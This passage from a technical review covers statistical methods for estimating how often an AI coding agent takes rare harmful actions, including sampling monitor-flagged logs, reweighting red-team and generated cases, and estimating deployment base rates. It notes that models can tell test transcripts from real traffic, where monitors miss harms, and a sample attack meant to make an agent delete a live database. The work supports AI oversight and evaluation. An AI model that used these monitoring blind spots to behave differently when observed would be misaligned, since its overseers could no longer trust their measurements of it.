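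With only 2,000 labels for a million actions, no allocation can give a precise estimate, because some actions must have a weight of at least 500. To reduce the standard error to 20, the evaluators would need about 57,000 labels with the best allocation, or 200,000 with random sampling. A more sensitive filter would help more than a better allocation. If they lowered the monitor's threshold until it flagged 50,000 actions, including 98 of the 100 harmful ones, 2,000 well-allocated labels would give a standard error of about 80. Waymo similarly sets its selection models to flag too much rather than too little.

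The square-root rule requires the harm rate in each group, which evaluators don't know in advance. They can estimate it from earlier samples, but Liu warns that people who upload bad videos may learn to get low scores. Evaluators can partly guard against this by choosing a fraction λ of the sample at random from all traffic and the rest by score. No weight can then exceed 1/λ times its value in a purely random sample. Liu suggests a λ between 0.1 and 0.5.

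Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, give each group labels in proportion to its size, because they consider the best allocation infeasible without many labels. Within each group, they favour the cases that look most likely to be errors. With 500 labels on a proprietary data set with a 0.44% error rate, the mean squared error was 6.3 times smaller than with random sampling. With 200 labels on an image collection with a 19% error rate, it was only 1.7 times smaller. Grouping protected against bad scores on a small breast cancer data set, where selection by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding the groups made it 1.65 times as efficient. With 2,500 labels on the proprietary data, however, selection by score alone did slightly better than selection with groups. None of their data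 sets had errors as rare as the agent's harmful actions.

### How platforms measure violating content

Social media platforms have used these methods for years to estimate how much content breaks their rules.

YouTube groups videos by classifier score and samples them roughly by the square-root rule. It then uses post-stratification, which multiplies the share of violations found in each group by the group's share of traffic and adds up the results. This also helps when some reviews are unfinished. If reviewers start with the highest scores, the unreviewed videos are mostly low-scoring, and a weighted average over the finished reviews would be biased. Post-stratification removes this bias as long as, within each score group, videos that break the rules are as likely to have been reviewed as videos that don't. YouTube calculates its intervals with a stratified version of the Wilson interval,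 which suits small proportions, because normal-approximation intervals performed poorly in simulations with fewer than about 100,000 samples. Liu reports more than three times as many violations in the sample and an interval over 30% narrower. Narrowing an interval by 30% normally takes about twice as many labels, so the gain in precision is smaller than the increase in violations found.

Pinterest estimates each day what share of views went to violating content. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, select items with a probability based on their views multiplied by a risk score. They add a small constant to the score so that even the safest-looking item has a chance. A language model labels the sample, and humans check some of its work. The estimator is the ratio form of Hansen–Hurwitz,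 where p is an item's probability of selection in one draw:

share of violating views = (sum of views × label / p) / (sum of views / p)

The 95% intervals use a normal approximation to the variance of this ratio. The risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. Dobi and colleagues don't report how much narrower the production intervals became, and YouTube's figures suggest that the number of labels needed fell by smaller factors. If the risk score were a true probability, multiplying by it would also favour risky items more strongly than the square-root rule does. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect changes of 5% to 6.5% between weekly averages. When its engineers update the risk model, they check that the old and new scores give the same estimate to within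 sampling error, since a change of scores should affect only the precision.

Meta also samples views. For some violations, it samples more heavily where they are more likely. For example, if people see more violations in Groups than in Feed, it samples Groups more heavily. It publishes 95% ranges, such as 0.18% to 0.20% of views, but only an upper limit for violations too rare to estimate. The agent's evaluators could also report an upper limit after finding no harm among the unflagged actions. Meta's account gives no sampling rates or measured gain in efficiency. The measurement covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram with more than 90% of views and excludes private messages, so violations in the excluded areas have no chance of selection.

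An estimate of total harm also gives an estimate of recall, because it supplies the denominator. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation, and Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that this should mean precision and recall. Their simulations show that stratified sampling with a trained classifier can estimate recall efficiently. But the recall estimate is as unstable as the estimate of total harm. The monitor's true recall is 80%. With the agent's 2,000 labels, the estimate is 100% if the evaluators find no harm among the unflagged actions and 7% if they find one case.

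### Why a prior correction would be wrong here

The agent's labelled sample is 0.4% harmful and its traffic 0.01%, so a prior correction may look necessary. Whether it is depends on how the evaluators selected the actions. As Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, show with Bayes' rule, for an action with features x

log-odds in the set = log-odds in deployment + ln [P(selected | harmful, x) / P(selected | benign, x)]

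If the evaluators select by label alone, the last term is the same for every action. In the balanced set it is 9.21, and the prior correction subtracts it. If they select by a score calculated from x, a harmful and a benign action with the same x have the same chance of selection. The ratio is then 1 and its logarithm is 0, so no correction is needed.

In the example, the labelled sample contains too much harm only because it contains too many flagged actions. Among flagged actions, 0.8% are harmful both in the sample and in deployment. A prior correction from 0.4% to 0.01% would divide the odds of harm for a flagged action by 40 and give a probability of 0.02%, which is far too low.

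This holds only if the monitor sees everything that affected selection. Suppose the evaluators choose sessions where a user complained, while the monitor reads only commands. Users complain more often about harmful actions, so a harmful command is more likely to enter the set than a harmless one with the same text. The last term is then positive and may differ between commands. Weighting still works if the evaluators know each session's chance of selection.

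### Calibrating and training with the weights

A calibration curve shows what share of the actions at each score are harmful. Evaluators often want this curve for a new monitor but have only a sample they selected with the old monitor. The new score doesn't contain all the information the old monitor used, so the unweighted curve is wrong.

Suppose 10,000 actions fall in one score range of the new monitor. The old monitor flagged 1,000 of them, of which 50 are harmful, and left 9,000 unflagged, of which 10 are harmful. The true share is 0.6%. With selection chances of 1 in 10 and 1 in 990, the sample contains about 100 flagged actions, five of them harmful, and nine unflagged ones. The unweighted share is 4.6%. Applying the ratio form within the score range corrects this:

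harmful share in range = (sum of y_i / q_i in the range) / (sum of 1 / q_i in the range)

With so few unflagged actions, any one sample will probably miss the ten harmful ones and give about 0.5%.

Pinterest uses a single weighted sample to estimate the share of several kinds of content in each of ten score ranges. In *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*, Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026) report that sampling by views alone put about 80% of the sample in the lowest range and only about 2% in each range above 0.3. Sampling by views multiplied by score put at least 7% in every range. They then used the resulting curve of share against score to predict that filtering would reduce two kinds of content by 26% and 36%, while direct labelling gave reductions of 19% and 23%. A curve measured on all traffic may therefore be somewhat wrong for traffic that a filter has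 changed. The paper's figures are illustrative, for confidentiality.

The same weights work in training. If the developer multiplies each action's loss by 1/q_i, the total equals, on average, the loss over all traffic. As with class weights, this helps when the model has the wrong form. In an invented example from Fithian and Hastie, eating oatmeal raises the risk of a rare disease for people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else, but the model allows oatmeal only one effect. Fitted to the whole population, the model estimates that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by 4.0. Fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people, it estimates 0.44, so oatmeal appears protective. Weighting brings the estimate back towards 4.0 but increases its variance.

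Fithian and Hastie propose local case-control sampling to reduce that problem. A rough pilot model scores every case, and each case stays in the sample with a probability equal to the pilot's error on it. A benign action that the pilot scores at 0.01% has a 0.01% chance of staying, and a harmful action with the same score has a 99.99% chance. The developer fits a logistic regression to the remaining cases and adds the pilot's log-odds to the result. If the model has the right form and the pilot is accurate and independent of the data, the variance of the estimates is twice that of a fit to the full data, however small the sample. With a good pilot, at most about 200 of the agent's million actions would remain. However, the method needs a label for every action before it selects any, so it saves computing time but not review time.

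### When nobody recorded the probabilities

Suppose the evaluators keep their 2,000 labels but lose the record of which actions the monitor had flagged and how many it had flagged in total. They have eight harmful actions, each of which might have a weight of 10 or 990, so their estimate of the total number of harmful actions could range from 80 to 7,920. They can't calculate precision or recall in deployment, or calibrate a new monitor. But probabilities from a model whose inputs include everything used to select the cases are still valid, at least for the kinds of action the sample covers well.

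Evaluators can sometimes reconstruct the weights. If they still have the logs and the version of the monitor that did the flagging, they can rerun that monitor on the logs and count the actions in each group. Pinterest makes this easier by saving the weights of the sampled items and the threshold that determined each day's selection.

If reviewers picked cases because they looked interesting, the selection probabilities are unknown and can't be reconstructed. If they labelled only flagged actions, the unflagged ones had no chance of selection, and weighting can't correct for that. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about estimating an agent's behaviour from logs, where the contribution of situations that never appear can't be identified without further assumptions. The agent's evaluators would estimate 80 harmful actions among the flagged ones, with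 a standard error of 27, and know nothing about the other 990,000 actions. Labelling a random sample of unflagged actions would at least give an upper limit on how many are harmful. If all 1,000 actions in a sample are harmless, there are probably fewer than 3,000 harmful actions among the unflagged. With a sample of 10,000 harmless actions, the limit falls to about 300.

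## Reweighting generated cases by likelihood ratio

A case that a red-teamer or a model wrote can't have a sampling weight, because it was never in the logs. If evaluators know how likely the case is in deployment and how likely the generating process was to produce it, they can instead weight it by the likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second. Estimating a rate with these weights is called importance sampling.

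### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the probability of case x in deployment and q(x) its probability under the generating process, known as the proposal. Let h(x) be 1 if the case is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The deployment harm rate is the average of h over cases drawn from p, written E_p[h]. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) turns it into an average over cases drawn from q:

E_p[h] = Σ p(x)·h(x) = Σ q(x)·[p(x)/q(x)]·h(x) = E_q[h·p/q]

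Evaluators draw k cases from the proposal and average h × p/q, where p is a case's probability in deployment and q is its probability under the proposal. If the proposal makes a harmful case 1,000 times as likely as it is in deployment, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a case. When p gives every logged action the same probability, this is the Hansen–Hurwitz estimate.

The formula requires q(x) to be above zero for every harmful case that can occur in deployment. A harmful case that the proposal can't produce adds nothing to the estimate, however many samples the evaluators draw. The proposal can leave out harmless cases because they contribute zero.

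A high share of harmful cases doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts. Divided by the square of the true rate, it is

relative variance = (1/k) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

where r is the share of the proposal's cases that are harmful, and D measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies them. D is zero if every harmful case becomes more likely by the same factor.

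If the harm rate is 10⁻⁴ and we draw 500 samples from deployment itself, r is 10⁻⁴ and D is zero, so the standard error is 4.5 times the harm rate. If we instead draw them from a proposal that produces harm half the time and amplifies all harm equally, r is 0.5 and D is still zero, so the standard error falls to 4.5% of the harm rate. If the proposal produces harm half the time but D is 100, the standard error is 63% of the harm rate.

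The ideal proposal produces only harmful cases, in the same relative proportions as in deployment. Every case then has a weight equal to the harm rate, so a single sample gives that rate exactly. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing the rate, but it shows what to aim for.

### Sampling from a more harm-prone model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to estimate how often a language model responds harmfully to a given prompt. They sample responses from a more harm-prone version of the model and reweight them to match the original model's distribution. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each, so multiplying these probabilities under each model gives p(x) and q(x) for the whole response. A judge model decides whether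 the response is harmful.

Angell and colleagues tested five open models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful response. Estimates from 1,000 weighted samples generally agreed with those from the 10,000 plain samples. They report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁴.

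The agreement is good evidence of accuracy at probabilities of 1% or 0.1%, but weak evidence at 0.01%. At 0.01%, 10,000 plain samples contain one harmful response on average, and a count of one is compatible with any probability from about 0.0003% to 0.06%. The comparison also excluded every request for which plain sampling had found no harm.

Long outputs are harder to reweight because the weight is a product of per-token ratios. If the harm-prone model makes each token 5% more likely, a 200-token response becomes about 17,000 times as likely, and an agent's session can run to many thousands of tokens. Angell and colleagues tested only single responses, but they show how to extend the formula to several turns by multiplying the ratios for the model's own turns. The user's turns cancel out as long as the same user, real or simulated, interacts with both models.

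### When the proposal misses a kind of harm

Suppose that on one fixed prompt the coding agent wrongly deletes files with probability 6×10⁻⁵ and leaks a password with probability 4×10⁻⁵, so the probability of harm is 10⁻⁴. The evaluators' proposal deletes files in 30% of its responses but otherwise behaves like the original agent, so it leaks passwords no more often.

| | File deletion | Password leak |
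|---|---|---|
| Probability under the original agent | 6×10⁻⁵ | 4×10⁻⁵ |
| Probability under the proposal | 0.3 | 2.8×10⁻⁵ |
| Weight of each occurrence | 0.0002 | 1.43 |
| Expected number in 1,000 samples | 300 | 0.03 |

In 97% of runs, the evaluators see no leak. Their estimate is close to 6×10⁻⁵, with a 95% interval of about 5.4×10⁻⁵ to 6.6×10⁻⁵, which excludes the true value. In the other 3%, a leak appears and the estimate jumps to about 1.5×10⁻³, 15 times too high. The estimator is still unbiased, but its true standard error is about 80 times the one they would calculate from a typical run.

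More samples narrow the interval long before they reveal the leak. With 10,000 samples, three-quarters of runs still contain no leak, and the interval shrinks to 5.8×10⁻⁵ to 6.2×10⁻⁵. The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem either, because the 300 deletions all have the same weight, which makes it 300, the highest possible value. Yang and colleagues, who call this problem under-coverage, warn that the weights of observed cases can't show whether the proposal covers harms nobody has observed.

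As with selection from logs, evaluators can cap the weights by drawing some responses from the original model. If a tenth of the responses come from it, no weight can exceed 10. This protects against a proposal that suppresses leaks, but only about 3% of 1,000-sample runs would still contain a leak.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, measured the effect of under-coverage on a small model that writes children's stories. They prepared proposals for stories above a toxicity threshold. The model wrote such stories with probability 4.4×10⁻⁵. Angell and colleagues' method came within 3% of this figure, and an older method, twisted sequential Monte Carlo, came within 8%. They then lowered the threshold, which raised the true probability to 2.9×10⁻⁴, and reused the same samples. The new estimates were 58% and 61% too low.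 A red team would have the same problem if the company widened its definition of harm after the team had generated its attacks.

### Other estimators

Liu and colleagues' own method, weighted ensemble sampling, avoids the problem of a changed definition by sampling every token from the original model. It starts many responses in parallel and gives each an equal share of the probability. At intervals, it groups the unfinished responses by signs of where they are heading, copies responses in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones. It then divides each group's total probability equally among its members. The estimate is unbiased however the responses are grouped. After the threshold changed, estimates from the three versions that grouped early text by the model's internal states were within about 2% of the new rate.

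An unbiased method can still estimate zero in most runs. On another story prompt, where the toxic rate was 1.2×10⁻⁵, random grouping did so in 91% of runs. The best grouping needed about half as many samples as plain sampling, but the spread between runs was still larger than the rate itself. On three categories of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, the method's average estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. But those harmful responses were not very rare, with probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%.

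Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, build a chain of responses. Each step rewrites the end of the current response, then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that favors extreme scores. They combine chains that favor extreme scores to different degrees and reweight the responses to estimate probabilities under the original model. They reached scores that never appeared in about four million ordinary samples, but the scores measured readability and the probability of the text, not harm. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities, it found none with a probability below about 10⁻⁵.

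Yang and colleagues also sample from an altered model. They tested their estimator on 319 events, mostly the appearance of particular words, because they could calculate accurate reference probabilities for these. For single-word events rarer than 10⁻⁷, the estimator used over 800 times less computation than plain sampling on average, including the computation needed to prepare the proposal. With 128 samples, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the truth. This is precise enough to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, but not precise enough to calibrate a monitor.

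The advantage disappears for more common events. For one sequence of words with a probability of 0.26%, the method needed 12 times fewer samples than plain sampling, but about 59 times as much compute overall because of the work of preparing the proposal. Events that can happen in more ways are also harder to cover. The method needed 1,020 times fewer samples for three words in a fixed order (probability about 6×10⁻⁶), but only 196 times fewer for three words in any order (about 4×10⁻⁶). Harm by a coding agent can happen in far more ways than three words can be ordered, so these gains may not carry over.

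### From one prompt to all prompts

The estimators described so far work on one prompt at a time, for which the original model and the proposal supply the probabilities of every response. The harm rate in deployment also depends on which prompts people send:

deployment harm rate = Σ p(prompt) × P(harm | prompt)

Small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful response rose from 1.3×10⁻⁷ for the original wording to 0.28 for the riskiest new one. If one user in 10,000 chose the risky wording and everyone else the original, over 99% of the harm would come from that one user, so even an accurate estimate for the original wording would be almost irrelevant to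 the overall rate.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst case among prompts they had set aside, with good results, but those prompts came from the same pool of rewordings. The prediction would hold in deployment only if customers' prompts had the same distribution as the pool.

Nobody can calculate how likely a red-teamer was to write a particular attack by hand, such as a request to tidy up some old backups that is meant to make the agent delete a live database. If a language model wrote the attack, q can be calculated from the model's token probabilities, but p, the probability that a customer would send the same text, is still unknown.

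Some researchers avoid this difficulty by specifying the distribution of prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates how often a model's most likely next token is a given target, for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It uses multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into more common steps. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. The method searches the model's internal activations instead of possible texts, because importance sampling over texts often finds no trigger and gives an estimate of zero. However, it requires fitting a distribution to the activations, and errors in the fit bias the result. The method had less bias than the main alternative, but the alternative did better when underestimates were penalised heavily, because it tended to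 overestimate.

In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate the rate of successful attacks in a population where an assumed fraction η of users are attackers. They estimate how often a safety score crosses a threshold, then multiply that frequency by the score's precision divided by its recall. For η of at least 0.1%, the estimates were within 2.6% of the reference values on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The result depends on the assumed η. Precision and recall also have to come from labelled cases in the target population, and a red team usually lacks such cases.

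### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

Evaluators who can't calculate p or q may still be able to estimate the ratio between them. They pool the test cases with unlabelled deployment cases and train a classifier to tell the two apart. If d(x) is the classifier's probability that case x came from deployment, Bayes' rule gives

p(x)/q(x) = d(x)/(1 − d(x)) × (number of test cases / number of deployment cases)

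With equal numbers of real and generated cases, a test case that the classifier gives a 20% chance of being real gets a weight of 0.25, and one that it gives a 50% chance gets a weight of 1. Evaluators don't need to know which deployment cases are harmful, but they have to assume that the agent behaves the same way in a test as it would in the same situation in deployment.

The method relies on some test cases looking real. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked this for tests at OpenAI. They gave complete transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was an evaluation or real traffic. GPT-5.2 classed 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each category of traditional test as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of production conversations.

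Suppose evaluators take 1,000 tests from the category where GPT-5.2 recognised 98.9% of tests, and use its verdict as their only feature. The 11 tests it judged real have to represent the 94.6% of production it also judged real, so each gets a weight of 86. The other 989 get weights of about 0.05, and the effective sample size is 12. In a category where GPT-5.2 recognised every test, no weights could make the tests represent that 94.6% of production.

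Richer features allow finer weights, but the classifier's estimate of the ratio can be badly wrong even when it almost always identifies the source correctly. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) explains why with two normal distributions of variance 1, centred on m and −m. The true log-ratio at x is 2m·x. If m is 3, zero completely separates samples of 100 from each distribution about three-quarters of the time. When that happens, a logistic regression can always reduce its training loss by steepening its slope, so the slope grows without limit when it should be 6. At x = 0.5 the true ratio is about 20, but a slope of 60 would give about 10¹³.

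Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that classifiers tend to fail at estimating the ratio p/q when the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p/q) over cases from p, exceeds about 20. At a divergence of 20, a typical case from p is about 500 million times as likely under p as under q. In one of their experiments, error fell only linearly as the amount of data grew exponentially. For OpenAI's 98.9% category, GPT-5.2's verdicts alone imply a divergence of at least 4. The divergence between full transcripts could be far larger, but the figures don't show by how much. GPT-5.2 was also answering a question, not estimating a ratio.

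Rhodes and colleagues propose building a chain of intermediate data sets between the two distributions, so that neighbouring sets are hard to tell apart. A separate classifier estimates the ratio between each pair of neighbours, and the product of these estimates gives the full ratio. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) objects that each classifier is trained on its own pair but then applied to cases from the original distributions. It proposes training a single classifier on all the data sets together.

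Another remedy is to estimate a ratio that can't become extreme. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) compares p with the average of p and q, which gives a ratio of at most 2. But weighting by this ratio suits a set in which half the cases come from deployment, so evaluators would have to label real traffic. And a better estimate of p/q doesn't help if nearly all the weight still falls on a dozen tests.

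### Weighting on coarser features

GPT-5.2 detected tests largely by their format, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. Format may be unrelated to harm, so evaluators could leave it out and compute weights from a few features relevant to harm.

Suppose evaluators write a large set of tasks in which half the agent's actions involve production credentials, compared with 2% in deployment. In the tests, 0.4% of actions with credentials and 0.002% of actions without them are harmful. The unweighted harm rate is 0.2%. Weighting actions with credentials by 0.04 (2%/50%) and the others by 1.96 (98%/50%) reduces it to 0.01%. After weighting, the effective sample size is about half the number of actions.

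*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) shows when such weights are valid. The features must keep everything that predicts the outcome, and cases with the same features must have the same chance of each outcome in both sets. Irrelevant differences then average out, and the weights vary less. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) relies on a similar assumption to reweight a model's test scores to a deployment mix of item profiles.

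Red-team cases will often break this assumption. If the red-teamers wrote prompts to provoke misuse of credentials, the agent may cause harm in 0.4% of those actions in the tests but only 0.04% in deployment. The true harm rate is then about 0.003%, and the weighted estimate is 3.6 times too high. Adding a feature for how adversarial a prompt is would remove the bias, but the test and deployment cases would once again hardly overlap. Wang and Rudin (2017), in *Extreme Dimension Reduction for Handling Covariate Shift*, likewise found that reducing the features to very few helped only sometimes, because it introduced its own bias. Coarser features work well for removing differences in format, but they can't remove a difference that itself causes harm.

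Evaluators can avoid estimating the ratio for prompts by taking them from real traffic and generating only the responses. The prompts then have known sampling weights and the responses have known likelihood ratios. Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations with plain sampling, and GPT-5.2 classed the results as evaluations at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for production traffic. As future work, they suggest sampling more heavily where misbehaviour is likely and correcting for the bias. If dangerous prompts are rare, evaluators would have to select prompts by risk as well. They would still miss dangers that arise only from prompts nobody has sent yet.

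## Finding the deployment base rate

The prior correction is only as accurate as the π it uses. When the corrected probability is small, a π that is ten times too high makes the probability about ten times too high.

| Score on the enriched set | Corrected with π = 0.001% | With π = 0.01% (the true rate) | With π = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.009% | 0.09% | 0.9% |
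| 0.999 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 9% | 50% | 91% |

The error also changes which actions the monitor blocks. If π is ten times too high, the earlier blocking threshold of 0.9902, which assumes a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a needless block, would fall to 0.91. OpenAI's worst estimates from replayed conversations were off by nearly a factor of ten.

### Auditing a random sample

Evaluators can estimate the base rate π by labelling a random sample of deployment actions. If none of the n actions is harmful, the 95% upper limit on π is the rate that would give a 5% chance of finding no harmful actions. Solving (1 − π)^n = 0.05 gives roughly π = 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A limit of 0.01% therefore requires about 30,000 labelled actions with none harmful.

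A sample of 30,000 of the agent's actions contains three harmful ones on average, so its evaluators would probably find at least one. If they find exactly three, the 95% interval for π runs from 0.002% to 0.029%, a factor of 14. If they label 100,000 actions and find ten harmful ones, the interval runs from 0.005% to 0.018%. A stratified audit, which samples flagged actions more heavily, needs fewer labels for the same precision.

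These figures assume that the actions are independent and the labels correct, but actions from the same session tend to resemble each other. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the standard adjustment, which divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × c, where m is the number of cases per cluster and c is the correlation within a cluster. With 25 actions per session and a correlation of 0.1, 30,000 labels provide as much information as about 8,800 independent ones. Labelling mistakes also matter more when harm is rare. If reviewers wrongly mark one benign action in 10,000 as harmful, they double the agent's estimated harm rate. Since an audit produces few harmful labels, a second reviewer can check them all with little effort.

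An audit also has to count the same unit the monitor scores. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. For four of 328 prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response. Similarly, a harm rate per session can't serve as π for a monitor that scores single actions.

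### What a clean benchmark can show

Developers often already have a benchmark on which their model did nothing harmful, and they may want to use that result as evidence of a low π. Kaur calculates how strong this evidence is for a benchmark of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench. The last column below gives the factor by which a clean result raises the odds that the harm rate is half the value in the first column rather than the full value.

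| Harm rate on the benchmark's prompts | Chance of a clean result | Factor in favour of half that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 14 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 1.3 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 1.03 |

A clean result is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1% but almost no evidence against one of 0.01%. Shifting the odds between a rate p and half that rate by a factor F takes about 2 × ln(F)/p clean trials. At p = 0.01%, that is about 13,900 trials for a factor of two and 46,000 for a factor of ten. Kaur assumes that 100,000 trials is the most anyone could feasibly run. Even that many clean trials can't shift the odds by a factor of two if p is below about 0.0014%.

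One harmful output is stronger evidence for the higher rate when harm is rare. If the higher rate is 0.01%, one harmful output among the 520 nearly doubles the odds of that rate. If the higher rate is 1%, one harmful output favours the lower rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five.

All of this concerns the harm rate on the benchmark's own prompts. Kaur points out that a clean benchmark result puts no upper limit on the deployment rate without an assumption linking the two, since all the harm could come from requests the benchmark rarely includes. Kaur compared the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The average text similarity was 0.18 to 0.19 among benchmark prompts, but only about 0.06 between benchmark prompts and real queries. Those queries represent ordinary use, so the benchmarks may be closer to real attacks, but they still can't supply π.

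### Correcting a flag rate

The share of traffic that a monitor flags overstates a low harm rate, but evaluators who know the monitor's error rates can correct it. The flag rate f is the sum of correct and false alarms:

f = π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for medical screening:

π = (f − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

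Suppose a monitor flags 0.12% of an agent's actions, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.10%. The estimated base rate is 0.02% divided by 79.9%, or 0.025%. If the false-positive rate is really 0.11%, the estimate halves. At 0.12% it is zero, and at 0.13% it is negative. An error in recall changes the estimate much less. If recall were 70%, the estimate would be 0.029%.

The false-positive rate matters so much because the estimate is a small difference between two larger numbers. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a variance formula with separate terms for the flag rate, the recall and the false-positive rate. For this monitor, measuring the false-positive rate on 10,000 benign actions gives π a standard error of at least 0.04 percentage points, which is larger than π itself. Reducing the standard error to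 a fifth of π would take about 626,000 benign actions, while a random audit would need about 100,000 labels for the same precision. The problem is worse for the monitor in the running example, which has a false-positive rate of 1% measured on only 1,000 benign actions. The standard error there is 0.4 percentage points, or 40 times the agent's harm rate.

Edwards and colleagues show the same problem where the base rate is much higher. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance came from uncertainty in the false-positive rate, which the researchers estimated from a validation study with only 32 uninfected people.

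A study of COVID-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, became a well-known case in 2020. Fifty of 3,330 volunteers tested positive (1.5%), and the test had produced three false positives in 371 samples known to be negative (0.8%). After adjusting for demographics, the study's authors reported a prevalence of 2.75%, with a 95% interval of 2.01% to 3.49%. Other statisticians found far more uncertainty:

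- *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) calculated intervals by several methods, and all but one included zero.
- *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) arrived at 1.89%, with an interval of 0.09% to 3.51%.
- *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) calculated that lowering the false-positive rate by one point would raise the estimated prevalence by about 1.3 points.

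The agent's harmful actions are about a hundred times rarer than these infections were.

Evaluators can avoid the subtraction by reviewing the flagged actions to measure the monitor's precision in deployment. Then

π = f × precision / recall

In a million actions, the monitor with the 0.12% flag rate raises 1,200 flags. If reviewers find 200 harmful actions among them, the estimate is 200/0.8 = 250 per million, or 0.025%. This takes 1,200 labels and doesn't require knowing the false-positive rate. The estimate still depends on recall, but the error is proportional, so if the true recall is 40% instead of 80%, π is twice the estimate. When reviewers can label flagged actions, this method is clearly better than subtracting an assumed false-positive rate. They still need to label a sample of unflagged actions to check the recall.

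### Estimating the rate from unlabelled scores

If nobody can review any deployment actions, the scores themselves contain some information about π. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed finding the π that makes the observed scores most likely. They used expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for estimating quantities from incomplete data:

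1. Set π equal to the enriched share ρ.
2. Apply the prior correction to every deployment score, using the current π.
3. Average the corrected probabilities and use the result as the new π.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until π stops changing.

In the running example, suppose the monitor only reports whether it raises an alarm. On the balanced set, the probability of harm is 98.8% after an alarm and 16.8% without one. In a week of deployment, the monitor raises an alarm on 1.008% of actions. The first round averages the two probabilities, weighted by how often each outcome occurs in deployment, and lowers π from 50% to 17.6%. The next three rounds give 5.1%, 1.9% and 1.0%. After 100 rounds the estimate is still about twice the true rate of 0.01%, and it takes almost 400 to come within 10% of the true rate. Saerens and colleagues needed at most five rounds in a simulation where the rarer class made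 up at least 10% of cases. Here, however, stopping after five rounds would give a rate 65 times too high.

The convergence is slow because different low harm rates produce nearly the same alarm rate. One round of EM lowers a starting estimate of 0.1%, ten times the true rate, only to 0.095%. With two classes, there is no need to iterate. *The Law of Total Odds* (Tasche, 2013) shows that the EM estimate solves a single equation, which a computer can solve directly. The equation has a solution strictly between 0 and 1 only if the averages of P(x | harmful)/P(x | benign) and of its inverse over the deployment cases both exceed 1. In the example, the first average is 1.006. If the monitor's false-positive rate in deployment were 0.992% instead of 1%, that average would fall to 1 and the estimated harm rate would be zero.

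When the only data are alarms, EM gives the same answer as Rogan–Gladen. It can do better with detailed scores, because some harmful actions may score in a range that benign actions almost never reach, but the scores have to be well calibrated in that range.

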